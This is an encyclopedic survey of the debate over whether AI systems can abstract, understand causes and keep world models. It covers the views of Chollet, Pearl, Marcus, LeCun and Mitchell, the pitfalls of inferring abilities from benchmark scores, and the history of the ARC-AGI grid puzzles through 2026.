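# Tests of abstraction, causal understanding and world models in AI systems

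## The abilities AI systems are said to lack

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and do the full range of things people can. Researchers disagree about whether current AI is far from AGI, close to it or already there. Much of the disagreement concerns five abilities: finding a general rule from a few examples, telling causation from correlation, keeping a lasting model of one's surroundings, planning over many steps, and acting sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Critics say that AI systems lack some or all of these abilities, however well they write or calculate. Other researchers respond that the abilities appear without special design once a system has trained on enough data.

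### Language models and how researchers test them

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe how developers build them. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous body of text from the web, books and other collections. At each step, the network receives a passage with part of it hidden (the next word, in most chatbots) and predicts the missing part. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the correct text more probable. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the network. The result is a very complex statistical model of how words and phrases go together, which can produce new text by repeatedly predicting a word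 and adding it to the passage.

That phase is called pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training, which includes refining the model for particular tasks. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which are language models that have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can try several approaches and drop the bad ones. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, described the arrival of these systems as comparable in importance to the invention of language models.

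An agent is a model that acts in steps. It issues an action, such as a line of code or a move in a game, receives the result and selects the next action. A model on its own only turns an input into an output, so to act in steps it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and gives it tools. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score in September 2026 on a set of unfamiliar games was about 63 per cent with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and nearly 100 per cent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had already raised older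 models to high scores on the public version of the games without changing the models themselves.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because language models train on much of the public web, their training data can include test items or close relatives of them. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated model may score well from something like recall. The standard defence is a held-out set of items, which testers keep from developers so that nobody can train on them. A model can also score well by finding a shortcut, a regularity in the test that yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. A held-out set does not prevent this if its items share the regularity.

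### A cup in an unfamiliar kitchen

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of the field, opens with the question of what happens to a glass knocked off a table. A chatbot will produce several hundred words on potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves, while a child of five or six will say that the glass breaks. The child's answer is short, but a person who saw somebody push a cup off a table in an unfamiliar kitchen would draw on several abilities that are easy to confuse.

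An onlooker who sees an oddly shaped cup fall towards an oddly coloured floor has no memory that matches the scene exactly. Expecting the cup to break requires abstraction, which means finding a general rule in earlier cases (brittle things break on hard floors) and applying it to something that looks different.

Suppose a door slams just as someone pushes a cup off a table. An onlooker with causal understanding knows that the push made the cup fall and the slam did not. Causal understanding also supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, the cup would have survived if someone had caught it at the table's edge, but stopping the door from slamming would have made no difference.

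A world model is a representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes. Keeping track of things that are out of sight takes such a model. For example, if pieces of something land behind a table, someone who comes back ten minutes later should still expect them to be there. AI-made video is a familiar example of what happens when a world model is missing. In one example from Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, a dog runs behind a love seat, its collar disappears, and the love seat then turns into a sofa.

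Planning includes putting actions in the right order. If a cup has broken on the kitchen floor and a barefoot toddler is on the way, an onlooker should shut the door before finding a broom and sweeping up. Another ability is recognizing when an unusual case needs a different answer. Predicting that a falling cup will break is almost always right, but it is wrong if the cup is steel or the floor is thick rubber matting.

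These abilities depend on each other. To choose between the broom and the door, the onlooker must foresee what each action would lead to, so planning needs a world model. That model has to include causes, because a record of what usually follows what would give wrong predictions once the onlooker intervened. Causal knowledge learned in one kitchen is of little use in an unfamiliar one without abstraction, and the steel cup tests whether the onlooker learned a rule about brittleness or only about cups. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) puts a similar chain at the root of intelligence: modelling a changing world, inferring its state and the likely effects of one's actions, and choosing actions flexibly. ARC Prize adds exploration, which the onlooker would need if they didn't know which cupboard held the broom.

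Because of these links, a failed clean-up does not show which ability the system lacked. Its planner may have worked correctly from a faulty world model.

### Who says what is missing

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded ARC Prize, argues that AI systems adapt poorly to new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what its makers built in, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. By this definition, skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence. As ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI*, developers with unlimited training data can produce a high level of skill, which hides how well the system copes with problems they did not anticipate. In late 2025, Chollet (2025) told a workshop in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining,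 the dominant method, "has plateaued on true generalization".

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematical work on cause and effect, arranges questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: which things occur together, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened otherwise. In 2018 he contended that machine learning had not got past the lowest rung. ChatGPT led him to retract part of that claim. He told his co-author Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had overlooked the causal information in text, which a program can repeat without any experience of the events. He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start from scratch on a new problem with the same structure. According to the summary in StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* (2026), he held in January 2026 that more data and computing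 power alone would not get language models past the limits of the ladder.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in June 2025, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, that language models lack world models, meaning stable, updatable records of the things they produce sentences about. ChatGPT may describe the actor Harry Shearer, who comes from Los Angeles, as British one day and American the next, although thousands of articles give his background. Around the end of 2024, Marcus had told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that these systems work well close to their training data but break down far enough away from it. He first showed this weakness in small networks in 1998. The gap between training cases and cases met in use is called distribution shift, and a case unlike nearly everything in the training data is called an outlier.

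Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says AI systems are poor at physical prediction and planning. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He added that almost none of the agents then available could predict the outcome of their own actions, and he considers acting without such predictions bad and possibly dangerous. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he explains that it is feasible to predict the next word but not every pixel of the next video frame, because most of the detail in a physical scene is unpredictable. LeCun has a stake in the argument because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models using a different approach.

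Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI systems lack concepts. In July 2021, in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she doubted that enough data alone would teach systems such as GPT-3 to abstract, and she traced their brittleness to a lack of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer later defined a concept as an internal mental model that contains causal knowledge. In their account, such models let people generalise, draw analogies, reason about what might have been and test a guess by acting on the world. If that is right, the lack of such models would largely explain the separate deficits.

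These critics have different views. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with classical AI, which uses explicit rules and records, and says he is unclear what LeCun means by a world model. Mitchell has doubts about the term itself. According to 蒋, she thinks it has come to stand for every shortcoming of existing AI, and that there is no agreement on what such a model would have to cover.

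### Do the abilities emerge with scale?

The opposing case starts from the observation that language models improve markedly as developers enlarge the networks and the training data. Some researchers concluded that "Scale is all you need". Tenenbaum, who doubts this, calls it the scaling thesis, which holds that world models, reasoning and social understanding will emerge from a simple mechanism for learning predictive patterns, given more data and computing power. The idea has some plausibility because training a system to predict text also pushes it to model what the text describes. For example, a system that has to guess the next word in thousands of stories about dropped cups would guess better if it somehow represented the cup, the height and the floor.

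Mitchell and Krakauer quote several people who were on this side of the debate in 2022. The linguist Christopher Manning saw signs that systems with "a degree of general intelligence" were emerging. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from the role a concept plays among other concepts. The boldest claim came in February 2026, in a Nature comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* answers yes, saying that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

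Scott Alexander gave Marcus a more modest reply in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that people do not have tidy world models either, but messy habits of thought that approximate one when all goes well. If so, a silly mistake may be evidence of a rough world model rather than none at all.

Surveys on different questions show how divided the field has been. In 2022, 51 per cent of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed. In a March 2025 survey, 76 per cent of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, a view that Chen and colleagues cite and oppose. A researcher could consistently hold both that understanding from text is possible and that current methods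 will not lead to AGI.

Tenenbaum bases his doubts on how minds develop. Children, and even mice, start out with brains built to model the world, which lets them learn quickly from little data. He contrasts this "growing up" with "scaling up". He also points to jaggedness, the field's term for excelling at hard tasks while failing at easy ones. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a very hard American high-school mathematics contest but got less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. This is good evidence that the model did not learn mathematics the way a child does, but weaker evidence against emergence, because an ability could emerge unevenly.

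Mitchell and Krakauer also leave open the possibility that correlations on a vast scale might serve the same function as understanding, but by a process that no human mind uses. If so, it would be unclear whether "shortcut" was still the right word for such correlations.

The argument has also become harder to settle because the systems changed during it. The original thesis was about bigger networks and more text, and Chollet's remark about a plateau was about pretraining. But much of the strength of reasoning models comes from post-training, and some of the strength of agents comes from the harness. When such a system passes a test that older models failed, believers in scale can count the result as evidence for their view, and so can critics who had said that pretraining would not be enough.

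### How far AI had come by December 2026

Many of the examples in this debate come from systems that are no longer current. Pearl was discussing the ChatGPT of 2023, and Marcus's examples from June 2025 include o3 and Grok 3. By February 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at some tasks that look simple.

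Some of the newer claims were also out of date within months. In March 2026 the best verified score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned above, was below 1 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed it. ARC Prize found that the model used its notes to turn each game into a compact symbolic world model, with the positions of objects, the rules and the moves to come. Five months before this result, LeCun had said that almost no agent could predict the results of its actions. This was no longer true of the best model in games on a grid. The result does not show that the model could do the same in a kitchen, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. ARC Prize called the result a step change in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI.

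## When a test result shows an ability

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in September 2026 measures its performance on one set of games. A researcher needs further assumptions to draw a conclusion about abstraction or world models from that score, as does anyone who concludes from a failed test that a system lacks an ability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers usually measure a model's performance on a task and then infer from it whether the model has the capacity they care about.

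The assumptions are easier to check once they are on paper. The argument from success runs:

1. The system scores well on the test.
2. No shortcut would produce that score.
3. The system did not, in effect, see the items in training.
4. The items sample the whole range of the ability.
5. Therefore, the system has the ability.

The argument from failure runs:

1. The system scores badly on the test.
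2. The cause is not poor perception, the answer format, lack of memory or a misread task.
3. The testers hold people to the same standard.
4. Therefore, the system lacks the ability.

Neither argument is a proof. Each relies on premises that rule out other explanations of the score, so its conclusion is no more certain than its least certain premise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single success or failure does not prove whether a system has a capacity.

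### From a high score to an ability

Sometimes a test score is unreliable. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which reordering the answer options in multiple-choice questions could change the results. Testers can check for this by shuffling the options, repeating the test and reporting how much the score changes.

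Even careful observers can mistake a shortcut for an ability. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions about arithmetic and music by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away. A board studied Hans in 1904 and judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping.

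When Pfungst took away the cue, the success stopped. With language models, testers can also take away the information needed to show the ability. If a model still answers questions about a story correctly after the tester has deleted the story, it must be using something else, such as wording that gives the answer away. CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions discussed later, turned out to contain shortcuts. Such controls catch only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

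A more open-ended check is to ask how the system got its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave reasoning models and people simple puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They asked each solver for the rule as well as the finished grid. According to Mitchell, who took part in the study, when the grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and models about 70 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples through an incidental feature, such as the digits that stood for the colours. A stated rule may not be the process that produced the grid, but these rules almost always matched the grid the model had drawn, even when the grid was wrong, which makes it more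 likely that they reflect how the model worked.

The premise about training includes the words "in effect" because a model can benefit from items it has never seen. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for piecing together an answer from similar questions and answers in the training data. The natural check is to test the model on new items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, scores fell significantly, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can become less informative even if no item leaks, because developers keep the methods that raise the score, and over time those methods come to fit that particular test.

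Testers can also keep a problem's logic and change its surface details. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what should pqrs become?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then set the puzzles in made-up alphabets, with some letters out of order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Without the human results, testers couldn't have told whether the new alphabets had simply made the puzzles harder for everyone.

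A change as small as adding an irrelevant detail can lead a model to the wrong answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small doesn't change the total, but in 2025 Apple researchers found that all the models they tested did much worse on problems with irrelevant details of this kind. These results apply only to the models tested, and newer ones may well ignore such details.

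The remaining premise is that the test items sample the whole ability. People take this premise for granted most readily because it holds fairly well for humans. A student who can solve hard equations can nearly always add, so an examiner need not test both. AI systems have jagged abilities, so the same inference is not safe for them. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Test designers can support the premise by describing the full range of possible tasks and then drawing items from it at random or by category. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about 17 per cent of benchmarks used any random sampling, while at least 27 per cent used whatever data was easily available.

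### Whether a test measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and reasoning and understanding are similar in this respect. A model that does well on a reasoning test with high construct validity can in some sense reason, but a high score on a test without it may be irrelevant or misleading. Mitchell argues in Science News that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability does not show that a model is better than them at the ability itself.

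Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

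These percentages are approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gaps are wide enough that they would remain even with a good deal of disagreement between readers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences.

The reviewers recommend that test designers define the ability, isolate it from other skills, choose representative items, disclose any reused data, guard against contamination, use statistics, study the errors and justify each step from definition to score. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its validity becomes doubtful when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model could fail because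 it lacks either skill.

Comparing a test with other tests can help show what it measures. Scores on a test of causal reasoning should rise and fall with scores on other tests of causal reasoning (convergent validity) and track scores on a vocabulary test less closely (discriminant validity). About a third of the papers in the review compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines both kinds of validity in 56 benchmarks.

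### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block challenged an assumption behind all of this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that even a perfect test, with no shortcuts or gaps, would not settle whether a system has an ability. He was criticizing a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That definition grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

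People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which at least one party's replies make sense, and record the list on tape. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Every reply is sensible, but Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

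Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence of his own skill at chess. Block rules out only some ways of producing behaviour, including a very simple search through an enormous memory. He does not require a thinking machine to work like a brain, and he would call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent.

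Nobody could build such a machine by ordinary means. Block estimates that an hour of conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it as a counterexample to a definition.

The philosopher Michael Pelczar takes the other side in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He imagines a giant workbook of spreadsheets that replaces someone's brain and controls the body exactly as the brain would have done. In his view, the resulting creature would have all the same beliefs, desires and intelligence as the original person. He treats conscious experience separately. His main argument is that beliefs and desires are whatever is chiefly responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them. He says this is the way the brain's outputs depend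 on its inputs, which the workbook shares. He adds that evolution favoured particular kinds of brain wiring mainly for the behaviour they supported.

Pelczar accepts that an opponent could resist both arguments by insisting that thinking includes how the brain does its job as well as what it gets done, so he considers reasons for this view. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that a lookup machine is static because someone wrote all its responses in advance. Pelczar replies that its later responses depend on its earlier ones, since each input determines which spreadsheet opens next. He also imagines that, before he was born, a demon wrote every possible response of his brain in a notebook, which it then used to move his brain from each state to the next. He thinks he would still have a mind, even though his responses were written in advance. Someone who shares Block's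 intuition may feel that the demon is doing the thinking, and the argument gives them little reason to think otherwise.

Block's machine meets every premise of the argument from success except the one about training. It does well, it needs no giveaway cues in the questions, and it can handle the whole range of hour-long conversations, but every possible test is already on its tape. A tester could discover this only by looking inside the machine or talking to it for more than an hour, because the tape covers any fresh question asked within the hour.

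Whether to object to Block's machine depends on why one requires that answers not be stored. Block objects because a stored answer reflects the thinking of whoever wrote it, not the machine's. Someone who cares only about behaviour can still rule out stored answers, because a model that has memorized the test may do badly on other questions. Block's machine would do well on those questions too, so this person has no reason to object to it.

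With real systems, the two camps can mostly use the same tests. No computer can store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so a model that keeps succeeding on truly new items must be working out at least part of its answers. It might still combine a large memory with a few tricks, a possibility Block himself raises. Even someone who cares only about behaviour has reason to look inside, because knowing a model's method helps predict what it will do in untested situations.

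### From a low score to a missing ability

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form, so the mistake doesn't show a missing ability. Failing to follow a sentence in Mandarin does show one if the speaker doesn't know the language.

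Infants drop their toys because they have trouble controlling their hands, but an observer could easily conclude that they know nothing of gravity. Psychologists found that infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. To tell whether a machine fails because it lacks an ability or because something else limits its performance, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

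Poor perception is a common cause of failure. Image-recognition systems used to change their answers when a picture was altered in ways no person could see, and some researchers took this as proof of an astonishing difference between machine and human vision. One team then designed alterations to fool systems that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina. Alterations that made these systems mistake a cat for a dog also made the cat look doglike to people. Models also did badly on the grid puzzles when they received the grids as images, but in some cases they still stated the intended rule and made mistakes about details such as the size of the grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that judging models by accuracy alone can overestimate their ability on text and underestimate it on images.

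The answer format can also hide an ability. Older image systems gave certain meaningless patterns the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, because they couldn't answer "none of these". In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that some small language models assigned probabilities to sentences in a way that reflected good grammar, yet did poorly when asked to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured output that may itself be difficult to produce. They suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries.

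Memory is harder to separate from the ability under test. Infants under about nine months did not search for hidden objects, and the psychologist Jean Piaget took this to mean that they did not realize the objects still existed. Later researchers argued that the infants may instead forget the object or be unable to coordinate a search. The harness determines how much of its history an AI agent can access, so people dispute whether a score with a better harness reflects the model's own ability. Critics of an Apple study of long puzzles similarly objected that the models ran out of room to write their answers.

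A system may also be doing a different task from the one the tester intended. Many image systems answered "elephant" when shown a cat with an elephant's skin texture. Researchers inferred that the systems could not recognize shapes, but ordinary training pictures had never required them to choose between shape and texture. The same kind of system answered "cat" after training on pictures in which texture did not indicate what the object was.

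Some failures remain after all these checks. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were plain, people and machines had the same two possible answers, and human eyesight was no advantage. Firestone accepts this as a real deficit in that kind of network. This is about as strong as an argument from failure can be, but it covers only one type of system in use before 2020.

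### Holding people to the same standard

Comparisons with people are often uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants may receive instructions, practice trials and checks on their attention, while the models receive the questions without this preparation. Many tests have no human comparison. Bean and colleagues found one in only 32 per cent of the papers. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a deeper bias he calls anthropofabulation, in which critics score machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would probably do badly on a scheme that rates systems by how brainlike their behaviour is.

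In a 2022 reply to Gary Marcus, Scott Alexander argued that a silly mistake may reflect a rough world model rather than none. He put the questions Marcus had asked GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right against GPT-3's 63 per cent. He argued that a five-year-old does what adults do, only less well, and that nobody thinks she lacks some part of the mind that adults have. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

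Alexander thinks logical reasoning develops from weaker abilities, given enough age, concentration and the right culture. A simpler explanation for the bear example may be that the man reasoned well but misread the task, or refused to accept a stranger's word about bears as a premise.

The reply weakens the inference from "it makes errors that no thinking person would make" to "it has no world model", because people do make such errors. But one child is a tiny sample, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Nor is the reply evidence that GPT-3 had a world model. Alexander himself gave about a 50 per cent chance that pattern-matching grows into world-modelling as networks get bigger.

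### Mitchell's principles for unfamiliar minds

On 4 December 2025 Mitchell gave a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, under the title *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. She argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals, since those minds are also unfamiliar and cannot explain themselves reliably. Her six principles, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026, are:

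1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a result.
5. Consider performance separately from competence.
6. Analyse failures, and welcome negative results.

She illustrates the human bias with a photograph of a monkey that seems to be grinning happily, an expression that signals terror in monkeys. People can make the same mistake when a model passes an exam designed for humans, because passing implies things about a human candidate that it may not imply about a model.

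Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more errors on equivalent tasks when the correct answer was text that rarely occurs in training data. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this pattern, which suggests that GPT-4's training to predict text still affected its answers when the frequency of a phrase was irrelevant to the question.

She considers the principle about controls perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with a dispute over experiments with infants. In 2007 researchers showed babies a puppet struggling to climb a hill, which a second puppet pushed up and a third pushed down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies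 preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal harder to recognize. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

That exchange took seventeen years, but new AI models may pass a test within months of earlier models failing it. Mitchell says that people who publish negative results about AI often hear that their work was unnecessary because the systems are improving so fast.

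## Abstraction: finding a rule from a few examples

Findings about abstraction have gone out of date just as quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that people did much better than GPT-4 on simple puzzles made of coloured grids. By December 2026, four teams had built systems that solved more than 85 per cent of a much harder set.

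Abstraction differs from recall and skill. Suppose someone learns that 2 ★ 3 = 7, 4 ★ 1 = 5 and 5 ★ 2 = 11, and has to work out 3 ★ 3. They can't recall the answer, because the star has no standard meaning. Skill at arithmetic helps, but they still have to discover that the star means "multiply, then add one", which gives 10. After a thousand such sums they would answer instantly, but their speed would be evidence of practice rather than abstraction.

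### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses chess to distinguish a skill from the ability to acquire skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A chess program can play better without that ability, because its programmers supplied what it needed. Chollet rejects the complaint, sometimes made by people in AI, that critics move the goalposts by announcing after each success that the task never required thinking. He argues that this complaint confuses a process with its product, because the intelligence was in the researchers who created the program.

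This is why his definition is about efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its weighting terms, the formula comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Generalization difficulty is high when the test cases differ greatly from the practice cases, and close to zero when they repeat them. Prior knowledge is whatever the makers built in that is relevant to the task, and experience is what the system gets from practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, one after three examples and the other after three million, the second is far less intelligent by this measure. Chollet defines these quantities using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces that data. No general method exists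 for finding the shortest program, so the formula can guide the design of tests, but nobody can use it to calculate a system's exact score.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly doctor who no longer learns easily may still make excellent diagnoses, and most people would call her intelligent, but those diagnoses would count for little on Chollet's measure.

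### The grid puzzles

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and gets credit only if every cell is right. Each task has its own rule, and the rules require only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number and simple geometry that children typically have before the age of four.

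A made-up puzzle, much smaller than a real one, shows how more than one rule can fit the examples. Each input is a row of three cells and each output is a single cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green | red |
| Example 2 | light blue, yellow, green | yellow |
| Test | red, orange, yellow | ? |

Most people would say the rule is to take the middle cell, so the answer is orange. But language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. In ARC's code the examples become 1 2 3 → 2 and 8 4 3 → 4, and the test becomes 2 7 4. A solver looking at digits might decide the output is the second-smallest number. That rule also fits both examples, but it gives 4, or yellow, on the test. If the test had been 2 4 7, both rules would have given 4, and nobody could have told from the score which one the solver had used.

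ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, which often combine several steps or give a shape a symbolic meaning that the solver must infer. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) gives a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt for ARC-AGI-2. The two ARC-AGI-2 figures are compatible if some people were very slow, since that would raise the average above the median.

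*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance as 100 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but that is the combined score of a group. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize selected tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, so the group score is necessarily 100 per cent. The average individual scored 60 per cent. A machine that scores 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does much better than a typical person, but worse than the group.

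### From 20 to 91 per cent

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used program search. This method starts with a library of small, hand-coded operations, such as rotating a grid or cropping it to one object. The computer tries combinations of them until it finds a program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test grid. The search becomes difficult for longer programs because the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones.

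Case and Danger's AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network, searches more selectively. It scores candidate programs on both length and errors, since a shorter program that fits the examples is more likely to express the rule. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each.

Test-time training produced the 2024 jump to 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. A neural network normally stops learning before anyone uses it. With this method, the solver keeps adjusting the network's numbers for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's own examples. Three examples are very few, so teams add altered copies, for instance with the grids rotated or the colours swapped. By the time the network receives the test grid, its numbers encode a program for that task. CompressARC, a 2025 entry, starts with random numbers, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes and then starts again for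 the next. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which is impressive by Chollet's measure because the network has no experience of any other puzzle.

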